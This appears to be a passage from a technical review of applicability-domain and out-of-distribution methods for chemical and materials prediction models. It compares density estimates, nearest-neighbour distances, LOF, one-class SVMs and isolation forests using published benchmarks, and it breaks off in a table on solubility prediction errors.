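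Density was measured in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density divided by 3,072, the number of values in an image. Lower values mean higher density. Glow gave 3.464 to new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 to the house numbers, so the average log density of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Two other kinds of generative model also gave higher density to the house numbers, and averaging five copies of Glow did not fix the problem. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

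Their explanation was that the house numbers sit inside the photographs. The two sets have about the same average image, but the house numbers vary less around it. If two distributions have the same mean, a second-order expansion gives the difference in average log density as

½ × trace of [H(S′ − S)],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log density, and S′ and S are the covariances of the foreign and the training data. Near a peak the second derivatives are negative, so a smaller spread means a higher density. As a check, the researchers moved the pixels of both image sets towards grey, and the likelihoods rose.

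Density estimates can have the same flaw without a neural network. If the training data have 100 features and follow a standard normal distribution, their average log density is 50 below the peak. Members of a foreign group with the same mean but half the standard deviation lie about 5 from the centre, and their average log density is only 12.5 below the peak. A density cut-off therefore accepts essentially all of them.

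A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed to refuse queries whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. Let E be the average of −ln p over the training data. For a batch of M queries, the test statistic is

|(1/M) Σ (−ln p(qᵢ)) − E|,

and the rule refuses the batch if the statistic exceeds a limit set by resampling held-out data. For one query and a standard normal distribution, the statistic is close to ½|‖q‖² − d|. The foreign group above scores about 37.5, while −ln p varies among ordinary points with a standard deviation of only 7.1.

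The test worked on several pairs of image data sets where a plain density cut-off had failed, but results for the same pair differed drastically between generative models. The test also cannot detect a foreign distribution if that distribution's typical inputs are typical of the model. With 100 standard normal features, for example, the query (10, 0, 0, …, 0) is ten standard deviations out in its first feature, yet it has exactly the average log density. The typicality test and the density cut-off both accept it, whereas the bounding box would reject it.

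Typicality is not the only proposed explanation, and Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that another group had considered it and judged it not to be a crucial factor. Nalisnick and colleagues also describe a likelihood-ratio method that compares the image model with a second model trained on perturbed images. This method divides by a background density, which Le Lan and Dinh recommend for other reasons. Later scores correct the likelihood for how simple an image is. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) traces misleading evaluations to a mismatch of distributions in the house-number dataset.

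Chemists seldom fit such models to their descriptors, but the same check is easy to apply there. If a batch of queries has a markedly higher average log density than held-out training data, it probably comes from a different distribution. This doesn't always make the predictions worse. A regression model may do well on molecules that are merely less varied than its training set, but a classifier of animals and vehicles has no right answer for a picture of a house number.

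### How each method suffers

With 1,000 training points and 100 standard normal features, Scott's rule gives a KDE a bandwidth of 0.94, so the nearest training point to an ordinary query is about 12 bandwidths away. An Epanechnikov kernel then gives practically every new query a score of zero, and a Gaussian kernel behaves much like a nearest-neighbour rule. A bandwidth based on distances between neighbours, as Schultz and colleagues use, grows with the number of features and so avoids the zero scores. Here it would be about 13.7, more than the typical distance of a point from the centre, so the estimate blurs all the training points together.

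With many features, a Gaussian mixture has too many covariances to estimate. Even a single normal distribution is hard to estimate with 100 features and 378 points, the size of the fish model's training set. Because the covariance is fitted to the training points, their squared Mahalanobis distances average 99.7, while those of new points from the same distribution average 137. A cut-off at the 95th percentile of the training distances would therefore refuse about three quarters of ordinary queries. Setting the cut-off on held-out points restores the intended 5% refusal rate, but queries are still ranked using a badly estimated covariance.

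The range of useful kernel widths for a one-class SVM shrinks as features are added. At scikit-learn's default width, a typical pair of points has a kernel value of e⁻², or 0.135. When all distances are close to their average, the kernel is nearly linear in the squared distance, so the weighted sum ranks queries by their distance to a single weighted centre, and the boundary cannot follow clusters or gaps. With a much narrower kernel, such as a width of 2 with 100 features, a typical pair has a kernel value of about 10⁻¹¹, so the rule accepts little except near-copies of the training points.

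Isolation forests choose the feature for each cut at random. If a query is unusual in only one of 1,000 features, its paths through a standard forest contain at most 800 cuts, so there is at least a 45% chance that none of them uses that feature. Adding trees makes it more likely that some cut does, but the share of cuts that use it stays at about one in 1,000.

### A test with up to 1,000 features

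Schultz and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice for a KDE. Their data were 408 pairs of a host metal and an impurity, and a random forest predicted the energy barrier that the impurity atom has to overcome to move through the metal. They repeated the test with 25, 50, 75, 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 features. The first 100 entered in order of importance and the rest at random. The score was F1, which combines precision P and recall R as

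F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

at the density cut-off that made it highest. It was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with the larger sets.

Schultz and colleagues describe the loss as not very large for so many extra features, but a loss of 0.09 would erase about half of the KDE's advantage over a rule that accepts every prediction. In their main test of this model, with 25 features, the KDE had an F1 of 0.92. Accepting every prediction would have given an F1 of 0.73, because 57% of the predictions were reliable.

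Still, the method did not collapse with 408 points and 1,000 features, even though it needs 842,000 points for ten features. This is probably because the features are averages, maxima, minima and similar summaries of the properties of two elements. The choice of host and impurity determines all 1,000 values, and many of them rise and fall together. Features that vary more independently could do more harm. The test covers one data set and one type of model, so the recommendation to use no more than about 50 features is a rule of thumb.

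### Low intrinsic dimension

Data with many features often vary in only a few ways. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes two ways this can happen: many features may be irrelevant noise, or the points may lie near a curve or surface. The second case makes density-based rules easier to use. If data with d features lie near a surface with r dimensions, the number of the n training points within a bandwidth h of a typical point is proportional to n × hʳ instead of n × hᵈ, as long as h is larger than the scatter around the surface. The amount of data required then depends mostly on r.

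Data that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional curve or surface have no ordinary density. The Carnegie Mellon University notes give the example of points spread along a circle of radius 1. A small disc of radius ε around one of them contains a share ε/π of the distribution and has an area of πε². The share divided by the area is 1/(π²ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Least-squares cross-validation then drives the bandwidth to zero. With a fixed bandwidth, the blurred density remains finite and still separates points on the circle from points off it, which is all a domain rule requires.

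Irrelevant noise is different because it adds real dimensions to the cloud of points. It is also hard to tell in advance which case applies. When Beyer and colleagues tried to estimate the dimension of two real data sets, the method failed because the first division of the space put most of the points in separate cells. It worked on artificial data with 100 features and a true dimension of 2, giving an estimate of 1.6.

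### Reducing the number of features

Feature selection keeps the features that matter most for the prediction. It is the only common remedy aimed at irrelevant features. In the test by Schultz and colleagues, adding features beyond the first 25 barely changed the model's error, so leaving them out would lose little accuracy.

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the features with combinations of them, ordered by how much the training data vary along each, and keeps the first few. Schultz and colleagues describe an earlier domain method that reduces the data to five components before drawing a convex hull. Going by Silverman's table, five is about as many as a few hundred points can support. PCA removes duplication well, but it ignores the property being predicted, so a large block of correlated, irrelevant descriptors can take up the first components and push out a single important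 feature.

Dimension reduction and feature selection can both hide the unusual inputs that a domain rule is meant to detect. Suppose a model has two features, and the training inputs are (1, 1.1), (2, 1.9), (3, 2.9) and (4, 4.1). The first principal component runs along the diagonal and accounts for 99.8% of the variation, so the second is dropped. The query (4, 1) has almost exactly the same position along the diagonal as the training mean, so any density estimate on the first component rates it as familiar. In the full space, however, the query is 2.12 from the diagonal, while no training point is more than 0.08 away. If feature selection keeps only the first feature, the query becomes identical to the training input (4, 4.1).

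The predictions can be badly wrong even when the score is reassuring. If the true property is x + 5(x − y), the four training values are 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5. A straight line in x alone fits them with errors of 0.5 and predicts 4 for the query, whose true value is 19. This error was hard to foresee from the training data because x and y barely differed there.

A chemical descriptor may never vary in the training set, such as the number of fluorine atoms when no training molecule contains fluorine. Feature selection drops this descriptor, and PCA gives it no weight. Even if the user keeps it, a standard isolation forest ignores it because it has no range of values to split. A query molecule with six fluorine atoms can then look similar to the training data if the other descriptors do not reflect the fluorine.

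The repair is cheap. Along with the density in the reduced space, the user can compute the distance from the query to its projection,

‖q − q̂‖,

where q̂ is the point rebuilt from the retained components, and refuse the query if this distance is beyond a cut-off from held-out data. In the example it is 2.12, and the rule refuses. For constant descriptors, a plain range check is enough. Neither check can say whether the discarded direction affects the property, so some of the refusals will be unnecessary.

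### Learned features

Another way to reduce the number of inputs is to use a neural network's internal features. These reflect the property being predicted as well as the inputs, so they should suppress much of the irrelevant variation. Schultz and colleagues suggest applying their KDE to such features but have not tried it. The Gaussian mixtures for interatomic potentials already use 8 to 128 learned features, and they detected unfamiliar atoms and shapes with some success.

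Learned features can lose information needed to recognize unfamiliar inputs, just as selection and PCA can, but it is harder to see what has been lost. Training pushes a network to keep whatever predicts the property on the training data, but not differences that never mattered there. Two inputs that differ only in such a way can end up with the same internal features, and no density estimate on those features can separate them. This may partly explain the poor results Yu and colleagues got on crystals, where even a classifier given the correct labels could barely tell withheld materials from familiar ones. Because the projection is not linear, there is also no simple residual to check unless the network can rebuild its input.

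Density estimation worked much better in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Non-parametric Density Estimation* (Ly, Nizinski and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The study examined computer-vision models that predict the processing history of uranium ore concentrates, the powders that mills produce from uranium ore. Ly and colleagues used a nonparametric density estimate, which assumes no particular shape for the distribution, to flag samples from outside the training distribution. Across eight foreign data sets, this method achieved an average area under the ROC curve of at least 0.91, with little extra computation.

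The difference from the result of about 0.5 on crystals is probably partly due to the choice of foreign data. A sample from a separate collection can differ in many ways at once, whereas a withheld class of crystals shares most of its chemistry with the rest. The uranium result shows how well the score identifies where a sample came from, but not how closely it tracks the size of the model's errors.

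## Comparisons with distance-based rules

A nearest-neighbour rule is also a density rule. With n training points and d features, the ball around a query that just reaches its k-th neighbour, at distance r, holds a share k/n of the data. Dividing this share by the ball's volume gives the estimate already met among the bandwidth rules, which ranks queries in the same order as r does:

f(q) = k/(nVrᵈ).

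V is again the volume of a ball of radius 1. In the five-point example with k = 2, the radii for the queries at 2.5, 7 and 10.5 are 0.5, 3 and 6.5, and the density estimates are 0.40, 0.067 and 0.031.

Chemists more often use the average distance to the k nearest points, which is similar to the k-nearest-neighbour density estimate but can rank queries differently. For k = 2, a query with neighbours at distances 1 and 5 has a smaller average distance than one with neighbours at 4 and 4, but a lower density estimate because its second neighbour is farther away.

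A kernel density estimate (KDE) normally uses one bandwidth everywhere, while a k-nearest-neighbour estimate expands a ball around each query point until it holds k data points. The relative error of the neighbour estimate is therefore about 1/√k in both dense and sparse regions. The relative error of a KDE is ten times as large where the density is a hundredth of its peak as it is at the peak. This favours the neighbour estimate near the edge of the data, although that estimate blurs the density more in sparse regions. The neighbour estimate also falls so slowly far from the data that its integral is infinite, but this doesn't affect the ranking of points.

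Distance to the mean also corresponds to the density of a single round normal distribution, so it misses structure that this distribution cannot represent, such as a gap between clusters. Neighbour distance does not have this limitation, so outperforming only the distance to the mean is not enough to justify using a density method.

### The local outlier factor

The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares the density around a query with the density around its neighbours. For a training point o, let kdist(o) be the distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from q to o is

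reach(q, o) = max(‖q − o‖, kdist(o)).

The maximum keeps the score steady when points nearly coincide. The local density ℓ(q) is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from q to its k nearest training points, and

LOF(q) = (average of ℓ(o) over those k points) / ℓ(q).

A value near 1 means the query's surroundings are about as crowded as those of its neighbours, and a larger value means the query's surroundings are emptier.

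Suppose one feature has a tight cluster of training inputs at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and a loose one at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. With k = 2, the scores of three queries are:

| Query | Average distance to two nearest | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 1.4 | 1.05 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 13 | 4.3 |

The inputs 13 and 1.4 have about the same neighbour distance. LOF separates them because a distance of 1 is ordinary in the loose cluster, near 13, and ten times the usual spacing in the tight cluster, near 1.4. But LOF scores 30 as less unusual than 1.4, even though 30 is 12 units from the nearest training input.

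Whether the correction helps depends on the property being predicted. If the property changes at the same rate everywhere, a measured value one unit away is equally informative near either cluster, and LOF rejects 1.4 unnecessarily. But if the tight cluster is a family of near-identical molecules, a query just outside it may behave quite differently from its members, and the plain distance does not reflect this.

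### Density against neighbours on the fish models

Sahigara and colleagues compared the rules on the two fish models from the start of the report, which they call Model 2 and Model 5. The first test set is the 95 chemicals set aside at random. The second is the 108 chemicals from another collection, EPI Suite, a package of models for estimating how chemicals behave in the environment.

The density rule used a Gaussian KDE with its cut-off at a low percentile of the training densities. For Model 2, it rejected 30.5% of the first test set and 42.6% of the second. Rules based on the average distance to five neighbours, with the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the training distances, rejected between 6% and 12%. The table gives the results on the second set, with Q² calculated only for the accepted chemicals.

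| Rule | Model 2: refused | Model 2: Q² | Model 5: refused | Model 5: Q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.616 | 0 | 0.633 |
| Bounding box | 2 | 0.678 | 1 | 0.634 |
| Convex hull | 31 | 0.721 | 21 | 0.643 |
| Distance to mean | 12 | 0.718 | 11 | 0.673 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5 | 0.624 | 6 | 0.621 |
| Five neighbours | 13 | 0.745 | 7 | 0.656 |
| Five neighbours, stricter cut-off | 31 | 0.767 | 22 | 0.743 |
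| Gaussian density | 46 | 0.766 | 47 | 0.813 |

For Model 2, the density rule gave a higher Q² than the looser neighbour rule (0.766 against 0.745), but it refused more than three times as many chemicals. The stricter neighbour rule, whose cut-off is the mean of the training scores plus half a standard deviation, is a fairer comparison. It reached a Q² of 0.767 and refused 15 fewer chemicals than the density rule.

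The published Q² values also allow an estimate of what the extra refusals achieved. Suppose the density rule refused the same 13 chemicals as the ordinary neighbour rule and 33 more. Those 33 then had an RMSE of about 0.72, hardly worse than the 0.65 of the chemicals that the density rule accepted. The 13 had an RMSE of about 1.5. (The paper prints a difference in RMSE of 1.342 between refused and accepted chemicals for the neighbour rule, but its Q² values imply about 0.86.)

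For Model 5, the density rule's 0.813 is the best result in the table, and no neighbour rule was strict enough to match its coverage. Results on the first test set are also mixed. For Model 2, the density rule raised Q² from 0.797 to 0.831, while the stricter neighbour rule lowered it to 0.787. For Model 5, the density rule reached 0.787 with 28 refusals, while a strict five-neighbour rule using Mahalanobis distances reached 0.792 with 21.

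All these differences depend on very few chemicals. One of the distance rules excluded only one chemical from the second set, which raised Model 2's Q² from 0.616 to 0.676. An increase this large implies that the model's prediction for that chemical was wrong by about 3.5 logarithmic units, a factor of roughly 3,000. Any rule that happens to exclude it achieves nearly half of the improvement credited to the ordinary neighbour rule.

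### Why the density rule refused so many

The density rule's high refusal rate on the first test set needs an explanation. The rule refused 29 of the 95 chemicals, but a cut-off at the 5th percentile should refuse about 5, because these chemicals came from the same random split as the training set.

The most likely cause is that each training chemical's own bump raised its density and therefore the cut-off. This is an inference from how Sahigara and colleagues describe their methods. They describe the density as the sum of the contributions of all the training chemicals, with no exception for the chemical being scored. For the neighbour rules, they measured each training chemical's distance only to other training chemicals. The convex hull has a similar bias because it contains every training point by construction, and it rejected 22 of the 95.

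The second piece of support comes from a comparison that Sahigara and colleagues published in 2013, using Model 2 and the first test set again. It includes several kinds of density estimate:

| Rule | Refused, of 95 | Q² |
|---|---|---|
| Five-neighbour distance | 8 | 0.797 |
| Density from the 15th neighbour | 4 | 0.806 |
| Gaussian KDE, bandwidth 0.462 | 10 | 0.794 |
| Gaussian KDE, adaptive bandwidth | 7 | 0.801 |
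| Epanechnikov KDE, bandwidth 1.961 | 8 | 0.799 |
| Gaussian KDE, bandwidth 0.237 | 29 | 0.831 |

The last row has the same number of refusals and the same Q² as the density rule of 2012, so it is probably the same rule. Cross-validation chose its narrow bandwidth. With five features, reducing the bandwidth from 0.462 to 0.237 makes each chemical's own bump about 28 times as high at its centre, which would raise the cut-off sharply. A narrow bandwidth also makes the estimate noisy, but noise alone cannot explain the refusals, because if training and test chemicals were scored in the same way, the rule would refuse only about 5% even with a useless score.

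With the wider bandwidth, the KDE rule gave nearly the same results as the five-neighbour rule. It rejected all eight chemicals that the five-neighbour rule rejected, plus two others. The version with an Epanechnikov kernel rejected six of those eight.

The strict rule's higher Q² comes from how the rules handled a few chemicals with large errors. Six of the 95 chemicals had errors of more than two standard units. The five-neighbour rule refused one of them, and the KDE with the narrow bandwidth refused four. Refusing 29 chemicals at random would catch about two of the six on average, and four or more about 7% of the time. The narrow KDE may therefore have detected something that the neighbour distance missed, but the evidence is weak. One could settle this by scoring each training chemical without its own kernel and comparing both rules at every coverage.

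### Choosing the rule by its errors

Kaneko made such a comparison using the curve of RMSE against coverage, which needs no cut-off. The candidates were the average distance to k neighbours and LOF, each with k from 1 to 30, and the one-class support vector machine (SVM) with nu from 0.01 to 0.50, giving 110 candidates for each of eight data sets. Kaneko set the SVM's kernel width separately, by maximising the variance of the kernel values. The table shows which candidate had the smallest area under the curve.

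| Data set | Best rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling point | kNN distance | k = 6 |
| Solubility in water | kNN distance | k = 30 |
| Melting point | kNN distance | k = 6 |
| Toxicity to a single-celled organism | kNN distance | k = 3 |
| Superconducting temperature | LOF | k = 1 |
| Thermoelectric efficiency | One-class SVM | nu = 0.02 |
| Tablet spectra, first set | One-class SVM | nu = 0.43 |
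| Tablet spectra, second set | One-class SVM | nu = 0.13 |

The neighbour distance performed best on all four molecular data sets, while more elaborate rules performed best on the four data sets of materials and spectra. The features for the two materials data sets are the fractions of each element in a material, and such data often contain tight series in which one fraction changes slightly. A local comparison could help with such series, which might explain the results for materials, but Kaneko did not test this.

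Nu varied widely, which is a reason not to fix it out of habit. Kaneko used only the ranking, so nu affected the results here through the weights, not the boundary. The score is closer to an ordinary kernel density estimate at a nu of 0.43 than at 0.02.

The winners' areas are too favourable, however, because Kaneko used the same cross-validated predictions to choose the best of 110 candidates and to report its curve. Even if all the candidates ranked queries equally well, one of them would have the lowest area by chance. The SVM also had 50 candidates for each data set while each of the other methods had 30, although neighbouring values of nu give similar rankings. The comparison is a sensible way to pick a rule, but fresh data would be needed to measure how much the chosen rule gains over, say, five neighbours. The comparison did not include KDEs, Gaussian mixtures or isolation forests.

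### Rules for chemical reactions

Rakhimbekova and colleagues avoided this problem with nested cross-validation. They chose the settings of each domain rule in an inner loop, then scored the result in an outer loop on reactions not used to choose them. They used four types of reaction: substitution, elimination, Diels–Alder reactions (which join two molecules into a ring) and tautomerisation (in which a molecule rearranges into another form of itself). A random forest predicted how fast each reaction goes or, for tautomerisation, where its equilibrium lies.

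They combined every rule with a check on the reaction type. The check rejects a reaction if no training reaction has the same reacting atoms with the same immediate surroundings. The next table compares two of the combined rules, both tuned to detect predictions with an error above three times the RMSE. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unreliable predictions rejected and the share of reliable predictions accepted.

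| Reaction type | Nearest neighbour: coverage | Nearest neighbour: balanced accuracy | One-class SVM: coverage | One-class SVM: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Diels–Alder | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Elimination | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Tautomerisation | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The one-class SVM accepted fewer reactions in every case and had no clear advantage in any other respect. Rakhimbekova and colleagues then ranked all the rules on coverage, detection of large errors and improvement in the model's accuracy. The one-class SVM was not in the top five for any reaction type or among the ten best rules overall. Those ten included two versions of the nearest-neighbour rule and the bounding box.

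The choice of kernel width may partly explain why the SVM rejected 71% of the Diels–Alder test reactions. A tutorial by Rakhimbekova and Nugmanov (2020), *Applicability domains for models predicting properties of chemical reactions*, applies the same rules to substitution reactions described by about 600 fragment counts. After standardisation, the average squared distance between two reactions is about 1,200. The tutorial tries five kernel widths, and with four of them a pair at that distance has a kernel value below 0.00001. With such narrow kernels, the SVM accepts little except near-copies of training reactions. The tutorial also limits nu to 0.3, so at most 30% of the training reactions can lie outside the boundary. If the published comparison used similar settings, narrow kernels would explain the high rejection rate. A wider kernel might have done better, but the neighbour rule did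 not need this tuning.

The highest-ranked rules used the measured values as well as the inputs. They included the disagreement between the trees of the random forest, the variance of each prediction from a Gaussian process (a model that predicts a distribution instead of a single value), and a classifier trained to recognise large errors. No rule was best for all four reaction types.

A further test on 105 reactions of one kind of substitution shows the limits of all these scores. Some of the reactions had a leaving group (the part of the molecule that breaks away) for which the random forest predicted almost the same rate every time. When tuned for the difference in RMSE, neither the disagreement between trees nor the error classifier rejected any reactions by itself. The check on reaction type did, and it reduced the RMSE from 0.84 to 0.64 while keeping 74% of the reactions. The nearest-neighbour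 rule tuned to detect large errors, combined with the same check, reduced the RMSE to 0.22 but kept only 17%. Most of the benefit came from a simple chemical fact, and a user would do well to look for one before fitting any density.

### Benchmarks on anomalies

The chemical comparisons cover about a dozen data sets. Anomaly detection researchers have tested the same methods on far more, mostly data on fraud, faults and diseases.

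Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, ran 14 unsupervised methods on 57 data sets with default settings. No method was statistically better than the rest. *FlexTab* (2026) also states that essentially all unsupervised methods are equivalent on the ADBench data.

Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*, compared 33 methods on 52 data sets and found that the extended isolation forest significantly outperformed most of the others. In their preprint a year earlier, which covered 32 methods and 52 data sets, they ranked the distance to the k-th neighbour first. The difference in performance between the top methods is probably small, since the revision changed which one ranked first.

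Their preprint also reviews earlier comparisons, and the best method varied among these too. Isolation forests came first or joint first in three of them, and LOF did in another. In one study, the one-class SVM was the worst of six methods unless it had a much larger set of labelled examples for tuning, which is consistent with its poor performance on reactions.

The largest comparison so far gives clearer differences. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, assembled 2,446 data sets and ranked 14 methods on each, averaging the older methods over a range of settings. The average ranks of the methods covered here, where lower is better, were:

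| Method | Average rank of 14 |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | 4.88 |
| LOF | 6.20 |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 6.68 |
| One-class SVM | 8.15 |
| Isolation forest | 9.56 |

OutFormer, a neural network trained in advance on many data sets, performed best overall and needs no fitting to new data. Its average rank was 4.84, barely better than that of the mixtures, but the difference was statistically significant. The mixtures were much slower than the other classical methods. They may also have ranked higher because some of the 800 synthetic data sets were generated from Gaussian mixtures.

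This benchmark is closer to how a domain rule is used than the earlier ones. Each method is trained only on normal points and then scores new points, just as a domain rule is fitted only to the predictor's training set. In ADBench, the training data also contain anomalies. This difference may explain why the isolation forest did so much worse here. As Sternby and colleagues pointed out, its trees isolate an anomalous query early only if some training point is extreme in a similar way. The results aren't directly comparable, though, because Bouman and colleagues' best method was the extended isolation forest and the data sets differ.

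Ding and colleagues also explain why the neighbour distance does so well on ADBench. One of the leading methods there estimates how much random noise it would take to turn a normal point into the query. Its simplest version ranks points in exactly the same order as their average squared distance to their k nearest neighbours. Another leading method was trained on synthetic anomalies made by inflating the variance of normal data. Ding and colleagues conclude that most anomalies in ADBench are of this kind, unusual in many features at once. Nearly half of its data sets also have fewer than 20 features, which suits distance-based methods. ADBench results are therefore less informative about queries that are unusual in only one or two features.

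Simple methods are still used as baselines. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (November 2026) still counts isolation forests, neighbour distances, LOF and one-class SVMs as competitive.

### Planted anomalies and wrong predictions

Which method performs best depends heavily on the kind of anomaly in the test. Han and colleagues showed this by generating four kinds of anomaly. They fitted a model to the normal points of a real data set, drew new normal points from the model, and altered it to produce anomalies.

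| Kind | How they made it | Best method without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Multiply the covariance of each mixture component by 5 | LOF |
| Global | Draw each feature uniformly from a range about 10% wider than the data | kNN distance |
| Dependency | Keep each feature's distribution but remove the links between features | kNN distance |
| Clustered | Multiply the component means by 5 | One-class SVM |

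LOF was best on local anomalies and poor on clustered ones, which can mask one another in the training data because they are near neighbours.

In each case the label records how a point arose. An applicability domain needs a label for whether the predictor gets the point wrong, which can be different, because a predictor can be right about a point labelled as an outlier and wrong about one labelled as normal.

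Many planted anomalies are easy to predict. When local anomalies are generated from a single normal distribution with one feature, 62% of them fall inside the region that holds 95% of the normal points. With five features, 18% still do. There is no reason to expect a predictor to fail on these anomalies, so a domain rule is right to accept them, although the benchmark scores this as an error. A dependency anomaly, which breaks the link between features, is harmless if the predictor uses only one of those features. A global anomaly may be harmless for a linear model when the true relation is linear.

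Conversely, a predictor can fail on inputs that no anomaly benchmark would label as anomalous. Five of the six chemicals with the largest errors in Sahigara and colleagues' first test set were ordinary by the five-neighbour rule. Noisy measurements, a missing feature or an abrupt change in the property could each produce such errors without making the input unusual.

The difference remains even when the labels come from real records. In about a third of Ding and colleagues' data sets, points are labelled as frauds, failures or similar events. Another third are classification problems in which the largest class counts as normal and the others as anomalies. Ding and colleagues also discarded real data sets in which a classifier with access to the labels could not separate the anomalies at least modestly well. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a chemist cannot discard a predictor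 because its errors are hard to foresee.

*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues more broadly that current benchmarks do not reflect the variety of anomalies in applications, from machine maintenance to scientific discovery. It proposes testing methods on scenarios built around an application's needs. For a domain rule, such a scenario would include a fitted predictor and its errors, as in Kaneko's comparison. Until a large-scale benchmark of this kind exists, anomaly benchmarks are most useful for ruling methods out, because a score that cannot find points unlike the training data is unlikely to find predictions that fail because their inputs are unlike that data.

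### When a more elaborate method pays

The average distance to about five nearest neighbours, with a cut-off set from held-out points, is a reasonable starting rule. How much other methods can improve on it depends on the shape of the data.

A gap in the training data does not by itself justify replacing a distance-based rule with a density estimate or one-class classifier. Suppose 378 training points lie in the earlier ring, between radii 0.9 and 1.1. The empty centre is 0.9 from the nearest point, about 30 times the typical distance between neighbours on the ring. The neighbour rule therefore rejects the centre, and it does not require choosing a bandwidth.

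The neighbour rule also works when the data form separate clusters with similar spacing. In the preprint by Bouman and colleagues, the average neighbour distance did best on data sets with local anomalies, while the extended isolation forest did best on those with global ones. According to slides by Bouman and colleagues, the data sets with local anomalies are largely those with several clusters, and the data sets with global anomalies are largely those with a single cluster. Several clusters are therefore a reason to prefer neighbour distances over the distance to the mean or an isolation forest, but not necessarily to fit a density.

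Uneven density in the training data can justify replacing a simple distance rule. With a single cut-off on distance, most false rejections occur in loose clusters, and a kernel density estimate with one bandwidth has the same problem. The local outlier factor corrects for this, as does a Gaussian mixture with a separate cut-off for each component. The correction is appropriate if the predictor is about as accurate in loose clusters as in tight ones, which a user can check by comparing held-out errors between them. If errors are larger in the loose clusters, the distance rule's stricter rejection there is justified.

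The clearest case for a mixture is a set of thin clusters that run in different directions. Suppose one cluster has training points at intervals of 1 along a line, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across it. One query lies on the line, midway between two points. Another lies 0.5 to the side of a training point. Their average distances to the five nearest points are about 1.30 and 1.37, so the neighbour rule hardly distinguishes them. But the second query is ten standard deviations off the line, in a direction in which the training data give almost no information about the property. A mixture component fitted to this cluster would reject it. A neighbour rule using Mahalanobis distance would also reject it if all the clusters ran in the same direction. When the directions differ, each cluster needs its own covariance. With five features, that means estimating 20 numbers per cluster, including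 the mean. The 378 chemicals of the fish models could support a few such clusters, but not dozens.

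## Does dense training data mean an accurate prediction?

Choosing among these rules matters only if models really do predict better where they have more training data nearby. The usual argument that they do has four premises:

- The features capture everything that affects the property.
- The property changes smoothly as the features change.
- The relation between features and property is the same for the query as for the training data.
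- The model bases its prediction on nearby training points.

A nearest-neighbour predictor shows how these lead to the conclusion. Suppose the true property g changes by at most L per unit of distance, each measurement has independent noise with variance σ², and the model predicts the average measured value of the k nearest training points. If the farthest of them is at distance r, the expected squared difference between the prediction and g(q) is at most

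L²r² + σ²/k.

The neighbour estimate of density, k/(nVrᵈ), is roughly equal to the true density p(q). Solving for r gives

r = (k/(nVp(q)))^(1/d).

Higher density therefore means closer neighbours, which reduces the upper limit on the error, but this effect weakens quickly as features are added. If the features vary independently, a tenfold rise in density shortens the neighbour distance r by 90% with one feature, 37% with five and only 2% with 100.

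### How each premise can fail

Two molecules can differ greatly in activity because of a feature that the descriptors leave out. Most common descriptors, like the structural kernels, cannot distinguish the mirror-image forms of a drug, so a query for one form can fall exactly on a training point for the other, even if the two bind very differently to a protein.

Smoothness fails at an activity cliff. If one extra methyl group stops a molecule from fitting into a protein's pocket, its potency can fall a hundredfold. The inequality above still holds, but only with an L so large that the limit is useless.

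The relation between the features and the predicted property can also change between training and use. Suppose a model learned the solubility of weak acids from measurements at pH 2, and a chemist compares its predictions with measurements at pH 7. By the standard formula for weak acids, an acid with a pKa of 4 is about 1,000 times as soluble at pH 7 as at pH 2. The prediction could therefore be wrong by three logarithmic units even for a molecule in the training data. If pH were recorded as a feature, a simple range check would reject the query.

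A linear model depends less on nearby data. Suppose the five training inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the property is exactly 2x, measured with a noise of 0.1. At x = 20 the leverage is 5.32, so the fitted line is typically wrong by 0.1 × √5.32 = 0.23 on a true value of 40. A nearest-neighbour model predicts about 20. Any density estimate gives x = 20 the same score for both models, so a cutoff that rejects the nearest-neighbour prediction also rejects the accurate linear one.

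A model that ignores local data can also be wrong in the densest region. If x has a standard normal distribution and the property is x², the best straight-line fit predicts 1 everywhere. Its error is 1 at x = 0, where the data are densest, and zero at x = 1.

Even when all four premises hold, noise can make predictions match new measurements less closely in a dense region than in a sparse one. Suppose the molecules in a dense region were measured by a quick screening test with a noise of 0.8, and those in a sparse region by a careful laboratory with a noise of 0.2. A five-neighbour average differs from a new measurement by about 0.88 in the dense region. In the sparse region the difference is about 0.22, or 0.55 if the greater distance to the neighbours adds an error of 0.5. More training data would average out the noise in the prediction, but not in the new measurement.

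These failures are not rare. Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023), in *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, counted them among 20,229 molecules with measured solubility in water. They split the data at random 1,000 times, so each molecule was a test case about 100 times. They scored each molecule on the size and variability of its prediction errors and classed the worst 20% as badly predicted. Separately, they ran 18 anomaly detectors on the molecular features and classed a molecule as unusual if at least two flagged it. The following table is derived from their counts.

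| Structure | Predicted well | Predicted badly | Share predicted badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,418 | 1,353 | 11% |
| Unusual | 5,765 | 2,693 | 32% |

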